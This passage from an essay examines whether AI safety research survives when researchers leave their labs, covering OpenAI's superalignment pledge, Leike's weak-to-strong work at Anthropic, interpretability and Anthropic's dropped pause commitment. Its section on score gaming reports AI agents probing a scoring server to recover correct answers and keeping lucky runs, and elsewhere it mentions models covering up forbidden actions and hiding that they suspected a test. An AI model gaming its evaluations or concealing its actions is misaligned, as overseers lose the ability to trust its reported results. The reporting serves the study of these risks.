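Carlsmith wrote the essay before starting the job, so it describes what he hoped to achieve. He was also joining to do work the company wanted. A researcher whose project has just lost its budget is in a weaker position, and may have to give up the project to keep their influence at the company.

A further objection is that people who leave to found a frontier company add a competitor to a race many of them already consider too fast.

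### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about leaving comes down to four questions of fact:

1. **Does the research continue?** Those in favour of leaving expect people to get on with their original question once they are free of product deadlines. Those against expect the group to scatter, or to drift towards whatever it can still afford to study.

2. **Does a new company keep its purpose?** Founders choose the priorities at first. If they then need revenue or investors to pay for compute, they may end up making the same trade-offs as the managers they left.

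3. **Can outsiders get enough compute and access?** A large grant can buy chips, but it can't oblige a lab to open its unreleased models. The answer may also differ from one agenda to another, and it could change quickly if labs become more secretive.

4. **Does the old lab get worse?** A lab may be able to replace one researcher but not a whole group. This is the hardest of the four to settle, because a lab that neglects safety after its researchers leave may have been about to do so anyway, which could be why they left.

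## OpenAI's superalignment research after its move to Anthropic

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is an unusually good test of whether research continues after its leader leaves. Leike and a colleague published experiments on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI in 2023 and at Anthropic in 2026, using the same measure of success both times.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

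*Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of Leike's team, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike told AXRP that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order. He thought the 20% share might be more than all other investments in alignment combined. If the share had been much larger, he said, people could have asked whether OpenAI was still able to train frontier models.

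The compute was a huge amount for about 20 people, and Leike doubted that the team would grow past a hundred within its four years. But his plan was to "turn compute into alignment". Once an AI system could do alignment research, the team could run many copies of it, so more chips would mean more research. GPT-4 wasn't smart enough to help much, so the team would need most of its compute later, and only if the plan worked.

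The team also had no product to justify the expense. Part of OpenAI's earlier alignment group did practical work on the company's current models. After ChatGPT's success, that work spread to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people. The superalignment team kept the group's other work, research on what Leike called "a problem that we don't have yet".

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20%, and suggested three readings. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, a number invented for illustration.

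| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total (chips × years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is far less than 20%, or even 5% a year. It is compatible with a schedule that left most of the compute until the end, which would have suited Leike's plan, but it seems unlikely that OpenAI was following one, because it repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped to decide on them. Neither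 replied to Kahn. OpenAI then closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total by 2024 and 2.5% by 2026. Few people seem to have noticed this limit. Senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research, without mentioning the 2023 cutoff (U.S. Senate, 2024).

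Altman's answer, on August 1, 2024, broadened the purpose of the compute. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to help align superintelligence, and it described this effort as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would make the pledge much easier to meet.

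### Leike's departure and the people who followed

According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote when he resigned that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time before they reached "a breaking point". He said his team had spent months "sailing against the wind".

Leike was at Anthropic by the end of the month. In his announcement, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he had come "to continue the superalignment mission" with a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three had been part of the plan at OpenAI. He did not mention two other parts of that plan, which were to automate the search for dangerous mechanisms inside models and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them.

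Anthropic already had people working on scalable oversight when Jan Leike joined, and they were to report to him, while he would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Neowin's *Former OpenAI safety head Jan Leike joins rival firm Anthropic*. Leike therefore didn't have to bring a whole team with him, which is a big advantage of moving to a rival lab that already values the work. By March 2025 Leike described himself on his web page as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. His own team was studying how to align an automated alignment researcher, which is almost exactly the goal OpenAI had announced in 2023. The team had added one topic, resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to break its rules.

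The best list of the people who did the original research is the twelve authors of the December 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. At least seven of them left OpenAI in 2024:

- **To Anthropic:** Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns. Burns, who had led the work on generalization, left Anthropic in 2026 for the short-lived job at the US government's AI standards centre.
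- **To a new company:** Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence.
- **Also left OpenAI:** Jeffrey Wu, whom Goldman names among the departures, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who are on the list in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*.

The other five, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, appear in neither account of the departures. Goldman does name Steven Bills, who had worked with Leike and Sutskever on using GPT-4 to explain how smaller models work. John Schulman, whom Burns and colleagues thank for technical advice, also spent about half a year at Anthropic. So some of Leike's old colleagues joined him there, but most of the group that wrote the paper did not.

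### How weak-to-strong generalization works

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model stands in for people and a large one for a system smarter than they are. Researchers run it in three steps:

1. They train a small model, the weak teacher, on questions with correct answers. The teacher then labels a new set of questions and gets some of them wrong.
2. They train a large model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. The student never sees the correct answers.
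3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done with perfect supervision. Its result is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak teacher and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (weak-supervised result − weak result) / (strong ceiling − weak result)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

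PGR is only informative when the gap is fairly wide. If the ceiling in this example were 62%, a chance gain of one percentage point would raise PGR by 0.5. Researchers can calculate PGR only for tasks where they know the right answers, so it can help them choose a method but can't show whether the method works on a problem beyond human ability.

A student model learns to predict its teacher's labels, and with unlimited data it should copy every mistake, so it isn't obvious why it would ever beat the teacher. Researchers hope that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from pre-training, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The labels would then only need to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for.

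### What the OpenAI team found in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, using a series of models built like GPT-4. The largest model used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

| Task | What the model had to do | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
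| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Predict which of several answers people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Letting the student first read the answers without the ratings |

Encouragingly, students almost always outperformed their teachers. The largest improvement came from the confidence method, which trains the student to keep its own answer even when it differs from the teacher's label. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method slightly hurt smaller students' performance.

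The researchers had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one, and so on. Some alignment researchers hope to reach superintelligence this way, with each generation of models helping to align the next. The method worked well for chess, made little difference on the language tasks and didn't help with reward modeling.

The weak result on reward modeling matters most because RLHF uses a reward model to score answers, which makes this task much closer to real alignment work than chess puzzles. Training the model on the text of the answers first raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but the team used the correct answers to find that moment, which nobody could do in practice. They concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further progress.

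"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also found that student models picked up their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. Larger students had more capacity to learn the teacher's mistakes, but they copied fewer of them than smaller students did.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models trained on vast amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting human mistakes, so they may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily than the strong models copied a small model's. Second, the strong models' pre-training data probably included human solutions to similar problems. No such solutions will exist for problems that only a superhuman system can solve, so the knowledge needed to solve them may be harder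 to elicit.

This research agenda was about as easy to take to another employer as experimental work gets. Burns and colleagues point out that the method works with any pair of models, doesn't require the newest ones and needs no human volunteers. They also published their code. But the GPT-4 series and the ChatGPT preference data belonged to OpenAI. Anyone who left could repeat the language and chess experiments on other models, but would need another source of preference data for the reward modeling.

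### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. In the study, Wen, Qiu, Leike, Kirchner and Joe Benton had AI agents look for better methods of weak-to-strong training, which combined two of the topics Leike had announced on arrival. Part of the work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open-weight models. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, this time with public data. To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

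Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, and they could exchange findings on a forum, share code and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples, and left the rest to the agents. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

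One simple method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another method obtained the strong model's own prediction for each example in several ways, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on similar examples, and combined the two into a corrected label. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and used the student to help correct them again. This method scored 0.78.

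Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic says they still reached almost three times the human baseline. In earlier trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to run a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it succeeded.

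The comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage, because they had far more working time than two people have in a week and could check their score as often as they liked. With enough attempts, some methods will score well partly by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated checking in effect turned their test data into data for choosing between methods.

Tasks the agents hadn't worked on provide a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgment, which was much poorer there. So at least one of the agents' methods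 was useful beyond a single dataset.

### Attempts to game the score

The agents also looked for ways to get a high PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the programs to find out. They also learned to sort programs by which AI model had probably written them, since some models made fewer mistakes.

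In the most ingenious attempt, agents used the scoring server to find correct answers. They submitted their predictions, changed one, and submitted again to see whether the PGR had gone up. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Other agents tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next one.

The researchers had predicted none of this. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work, and the agents found new ways around other patches. This matters for Leike's original plan to hand most alignment research over to AI systems. People could catch the cheating here because they knew the correct answers and could understand the methods. Without that knowledge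 and understanding, they might find it hard to tell an agent's false success from a real one.

### The test on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which chat answers people found more helpful. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They think this is because the method depends on the strong model having clear preferences, and Sonnet 4's base model showed only weak ones when asked to choose between answer A and answer B. They suspect that they posed the question poorly, and they had not tried letting the model reason before it chose.

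Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 might therefore have done better. The result still fits their broader warning that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

Almost anyone with $18,000 and some machine learning experience could have run the main experiment, because the student and teacher models are free to download and the agents ran on a model that Anthropic sold to the public. But the production test needed Sonnet 4's base model and Anthropic's data and training software. It was the only part of the study that could show whether the method improved a model people use, and the result was disappointing. A group that had left for a nonprofit could have reported the 0.97 but would probably never have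 found out about the half point in the production test.

### What continued and what changed

The research question changed little after the move. Wen and colleagues adapted their diagram of the problem from the 2023 paper, measured success with performance gap recovered (PGR) and used the original method as a baseline. They widened the search to any way of bringing out what a strong model knows, whether or not it relies on generalization. The weak-to-strong problem had also become a test of whether AI agents can do research.

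In August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The best agent method beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

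Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure, and their study has no weak teacher. They contrast these faults with problems like scalable oversight, where people can't reliably judge the answer. Their work continues the plan for an automated researcher but doesn't address how people can supervise something smarter than themselves. Anthropic says in its summary that it hasn't tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and that it plans to study the approach on production-grade models.

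In 2023, Leike wanted to have good methods for aligning an automated researcher within two years, to be mostly done with the researcher itself within three, and to have solved the core technical problem by mid-2027. He expected AI to learn to run experiments without much special effort, but thought alignment researchers would have to work on automating the harder task of deciding which experiments were worth running. By August 2026, just after the three-year mark, the agents could run experiments and come up with their own ideas for them. People still chose the problems and built the tests, so a large part of the harder task had yet to be automated.

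There is less continuity among the researchers. Only Leike and Kirchner appear on both the 2023 paper and the April 2026 study, and Leike isn't an author of the August one. Wen, who led the April study with Qiu, wasn't an author in 2023. This may be healthy for the agenda, because newcomers learned it from people who had worked on it from the start. It also means that the research at Anthropic depends on a few people from the original group, and that Anthropic had to supply most of the researchers.

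It is less clear whether Leike got the compute that OpenAI had refused him. An $18,000 experiment doesn't settle this, since even the superalignment team could presumably have afforded one. His plan needs enormous amounts of compute only once automated researchers are good enough to run in large numbers. The more significant gain so far is access to Sonnet 4 and the systems that trained it. The wider group he co-leads has also continued a broad range of work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes research on teaching models to report habits they picked up in training, and on whether teams of AI agents behave worse than single ones.

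Outsiders can check much more of the new work than of the old. In 2023 OpenAI released code, but its main results came from its own models. Wen and colleagues released their code, data, baselines and a working environment for the agents. Anyone can download the two Qwen models they used, but not Sonnet 4, so the Sonnet 4 result is harder to check.

Weak-to-strong generalization would almost certainly have survived without Leike's move. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites studies of image models, of reasoning, and of combining the method with debate. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of large language model theory, describes mathematical work on when a student will outperform its teacher. One approach relates the student's gain to how much it still disagrees with the teacher's labels after training on them, which fits the 2023 finding that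 the largest students copied the fewest mistakes. None of this work depended on anyone leaving OpenAI. Publishing the paper and its code did more to sustain research on the method than any one person's change of employer, but the move gave the plan for automated researchers a place to continue and a frontier model on which to test the results.

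## Anthropic: what its founders carried out of OpenAI and what became of it

Anthropic had a frontier model to offer Leike in 2024 because about a dozen people had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to build one. They left together, raised their own money and set their own priorities. Few safety researchers have had a better chance to continue their work elsewhere, although OpenAI had probably not stopped supporting it.

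### Why the founders left

Dario Amodei says he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for an article that To Vima republished. They found that disagreements about safety and honesty had become entangled with a long fight over power and credit.

One disagreement dates from 2017, when Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

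Two later incidents fit Amodei's complaint about honesty. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Sam Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. In 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of getting colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it.

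Other quarrels had less to do with safety. Amodei fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. He was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. When Altman promoted him to vice president of research in 2019, the terms included the same publicity that Brockman and Sutskever got. At the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei answered that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

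These motives may be impossible to separate. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic has a good reason to care who controls it, so a demand to report to the board could be about safety, rank or both. The people Hagey and Jin interviewed also had reason to favor one side, since the two companies were by then preparing rival stock market listings.

The best evidence of what Amodei wanted at the time is a memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company and wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

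### Whether OpenAI had dropped their research

Amodei was OpenAI's research director and later a vice president, and his teams launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, the most ambitious language models of their day. The superalignment team, by contrast, struggled to get compute.

Safety was part of the case for building these models. The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed Amodei in 2019, describes his reasoning in *Empire of AI* (2025). One of his teams had used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted to try the method on a system that could hold a real conversation about human values, which GPT-1 was too limited to do. He wanted to build GPT-3 using all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. Many researchers doubted the plan, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him.

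So OpenAI had not deprioritized Amodei's research in the ordinary sense. As long as larger language models were both better subjects for alignment experiments and better products, safety researchers and managers could want the same thing. But Amodei lacked the final say over governance and releases, and he left to get control of a lab. Anthropic is therefore a poor test of whether leaving can rescue research that an employer has neglected, but a much better test of whether a new company keeps its founders' purpose.

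### Human feedback after the move

When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, it listed research that its team had done before the company existed, including GPT-3, interpretability and learning from human preferences. Anthropic planned to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to integrate human feedback more closely into their development.

The work on human feedback went back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper that Amodei wrote with Paul Christiano, Tom Brown, Leike and others. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better one. The agent learned complex tasks from judgments on less than 1% of what it did. OpenAI then applied the method to language models.

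At Anthropic, the researchers made "what people prefer" a more definite target. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and tried simple ways to make it so, such as starting every conversation with examples of good behaviour. A second paper, in April 2022, described training such an assistant with RLHF. Some of the people giving feedback asked the model for real help, while others tried to provoke it into doing harm. The two kinds of feedback conflicted, because a model can avoid almost all harm by refusing to answer. Anthropic also released the data to help other labs train models that were closer to human preferences.

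The next step, in December 2022, was constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human judgments with a written list of principles, the constitution. It works in four stages:

1. A model answers a harmful request, such as how to read a partner's private messages. It then criticizes its answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrites it.
2. Researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
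3. The retrained model produces pairs of answers to more requests, and an AI model picks the one in each pair that better follows a principle.
4. These choices train a preference model, which scores the main model's answers as in ordinary RLHF. In the original experiments people still judged helpfulness, so only the judgments about harm came from AI.

The method reduces RLHF's dependence on human judges. It also lets outsiders read the principles and object to them. But a model applies those principles, and if it misapplies one, it will pass the mistake on to the model it is helping to train.

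This research question has survived at Anthropic, whose *Alignment* page still gives the aim of training its model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Carlsmith joined the company in 2025 to work on Claude's character, adding to a line of research that was then eight years old.

RLHF would have survived at OpenAI too. OpenAI kept using it after Anthropic's founders left, and it was an essential part of ChatGPT. A model that does what people ask is worth a lot of money, so both companies had a commercial reason to pay for the research. It is harder to say whether interpretability research would have survived at OpenAI, because for years it had no obvious use in a product.

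### Interpretability, from circuits to monitors

At OpenAI, Chris Olah led a group that tried to explain a neural network piece by piece. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that recognizes images, and looked for "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that do an identifiable job. A neuron that detects cars, for example, may take its input from neurons that detect windows and wheels, and respond when the windows are above the wheels.

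Some neurons had no single clear meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, recalls the most famous one, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret a circuit.

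Olah became a co-founder of Anthropic and started again with language models. In 2021 the new team compared its task to reverse-engineering a finished program into readable source code. The team wrote that understanding models in this way might explain current safety problems and even help anticipate those of models not yet built. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

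By its second funding round, Anthropic had reverse-engineered some small language models and begun to explain how large ones continue a pattern. One mechanism finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Ana Ortiz" and "Ana" comes up again, the mechanism makes "Ortiz" a more likely prediction. The team later trained a second network to separate a model's activity into individual concepts, and by 2024 they had used this method to find millions of concepts in a commercial version of Claude.

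Anthropic's interpretability researchers still could not explain a whole model. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. It now puts more effort into research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable, because newer models can solve more problems without it. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but tools that turn internal activity into text are already useful.

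One of these tools shows how different the new work is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Both are rewarded more for a closer reconstruction, so the first learns to write informative descriptions of the activity.

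Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is useful to know when trying to verify a model's good behaviour. But the training rewards descriptions only for helping with the reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools also leave the original question open, since a description of what a model is thinking doesn't explain how its parts produce the thought.

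Safety researchers at other labs have complained about this kind of move from a long-term problem to the problems of the next release. There are good reasons not to call it a loss of support. The team gives scientific reasons for its choice, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some of the old work also continues at Anthropic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) are still working toward reading a network like a computer program, though on a model with a single layer.

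Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions the team's shift, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata finds that with ordinary improvements to the design of image networks like InceptionV1, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and thinks the outlook for the original programme is much better than most people believe. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in it while OpenAI was discussing buying or partnering with Goodfire. If the hypothesis holds up, OpenAI could end up backing the aim that Anthropic's team has moved away from.

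### The two agendas by the four signs

| Sign of survival | Human feedback | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Same research question | Yes. The aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant has lasted since 2021 | In part. Most effort has moved from full explanation to near-term safety |
| Core of the same people | Yes at first, including Amodei and Brown | Split. Olah moved to Anthropic, while Cammarata is now at Goodfire |
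| Enough compute and access | Yes, on the company's own models | Yes, including models before release |
| Results others can check | In part. Anthropic released early data, but outsiders can't repeat Claude's training | In part. There is code for open-weight models, but outsiders can't repeat the audits of Claude |

The founders did best on compute and access. They could examine Opus 4.6 before its release without asking anyone's permission, but they had to build a company that could afford to train it.

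### How the research came to need customers

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, less than Resolution's 2026 grant. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the immediate term. In 2022, when it had about 40 employees, Anthropic raised $580 million in its next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year.

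These sums came largely from rich people, several of whom were worried about AI. The money could not have paid for frontier models for long. The founders believed that some safety problems appear only in large models, and they cited sudden changes in models' performance as evidence when they announced the second round. Research on such problems therefore had to keep up with the largest models, and the founders knew better than almost anyone how expensive that would be.

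Four of them, Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had helped to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI in January 2020. A language model's loss, *L*, is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The paper reported that when researchers spend their compute, *C*, efficiently, loss falls roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

The exponent is so small that reducing the loss by 10% takes about 8 times as much compute ((1/0.9)^20). A second 10% reduction brings the total to about 68 times the original amount. Later work changed the details, but a lab that wants steady progress must still multiply its spending.

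Donors can't do that for many years, but customers and investors can if they expect a return. Customers won't pay much for a model that is clearly worse than a rival's, so the company must spend part of its revenue on training the next one. It also needs chips to serve its existing customers. A lab that wanted a frontier model for its research therefore soon has to keep building new ones to pay its bills as well.

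Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. In November the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it. It was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

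In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing for investors and put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even at the rate of that $11.5 billion quarter, this is about 17 years of revenue, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing very fast.

Shareholders can't simply vote to change the company's priorities. The founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects to let them run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. If they leave, a trust set up for the public's long-term benefit takes over, but until then the founders and employees together can overrule it. So the founders have kept the control that Amodei wanted at OpenAI. The commercial pressure comes from what they have promised to buy, so they would feel it even if no investor complained.

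### The company as an extra competitor

Some of Anthropic's critics think the founders should never have started it. When people who know how to build frontier models leave one lab and set up another, the first lab has a new rival and more reason to hurry. Any safety research at the new lab has to make up for that added pressure.

According to Singh's article *Anthropic* in Open Magazine, the founders had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public because they feared starting a race. This let OpenAI reach the market first, which is good evidence that their concern was sincere. But OpenAI started the race anyway, which suggests that restraint by one company can achieve only so much.

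Hao reports that Google's leaders hesitated to bet on large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. That puts most of the immediate responsibility for the race on OpenAI. But ChatGPT grew out of GPT-3 and human feedback, and Anthropic's founders had worked on both, so their largest contribution to the race may have come before they left OpenAI. Once the race was under way, OpenAI and Google would have competed hard even without Anthropic, and nobody can say with much confidence how much Anthropic has sped them up.

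Amodei answers that he hopes rivals will copy good practice, which he calls the "race to the top". In October 2026 he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had asked what Anthropic really stood for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei writes that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. Calvin had complained about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but his own argument comes close to the same claim.

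The argument lacks a point at which Anthropic should stop. If influence depends on being at the frontier, Anthropic has a reason to match each more capable model a rival builds, however dangerous the models have become. A promise to pause was supposed to set a limit.

### The promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safeguards policy that Amodei says OpenAI and Google copied. The policy also committed the company to pause if the safeguards for a more capable model weren't ready, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

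Amodei told Calvin the change was justified because the company needed flexibility. Anthropic still favours slowing down if everyone does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on pace and describes a plan to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of the company's own risk teams. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement.

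There is a respectable case for this. If one company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from people who care less about safety. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main changes since then are that the models are much more capable and a pause would cost the company far more.

The company also publishes dated safety goals. In February it committed to building, by January 2027, an automated method that would match hundreds of outside testers at finding holes in its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, three months early. The goal was more specific than most safety promises companies make, and meeting it was an achievement. But it can't replace a commitment to pause, because it never required Anthropic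 to give up its place at the frontier.

The change also weakens the case for a race to the top, because companies that copy one another's good policies can also copy one another's retreats. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a general trend. Anthropic may not have caused it, since every company was under similar pressure, but by then its example was no longer leading other companies in the direction Amodei had hoped.

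### What Coxon and Hubinger agreed on

Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his comparison of them carries some weight. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the safety research was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that he told readers both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety.

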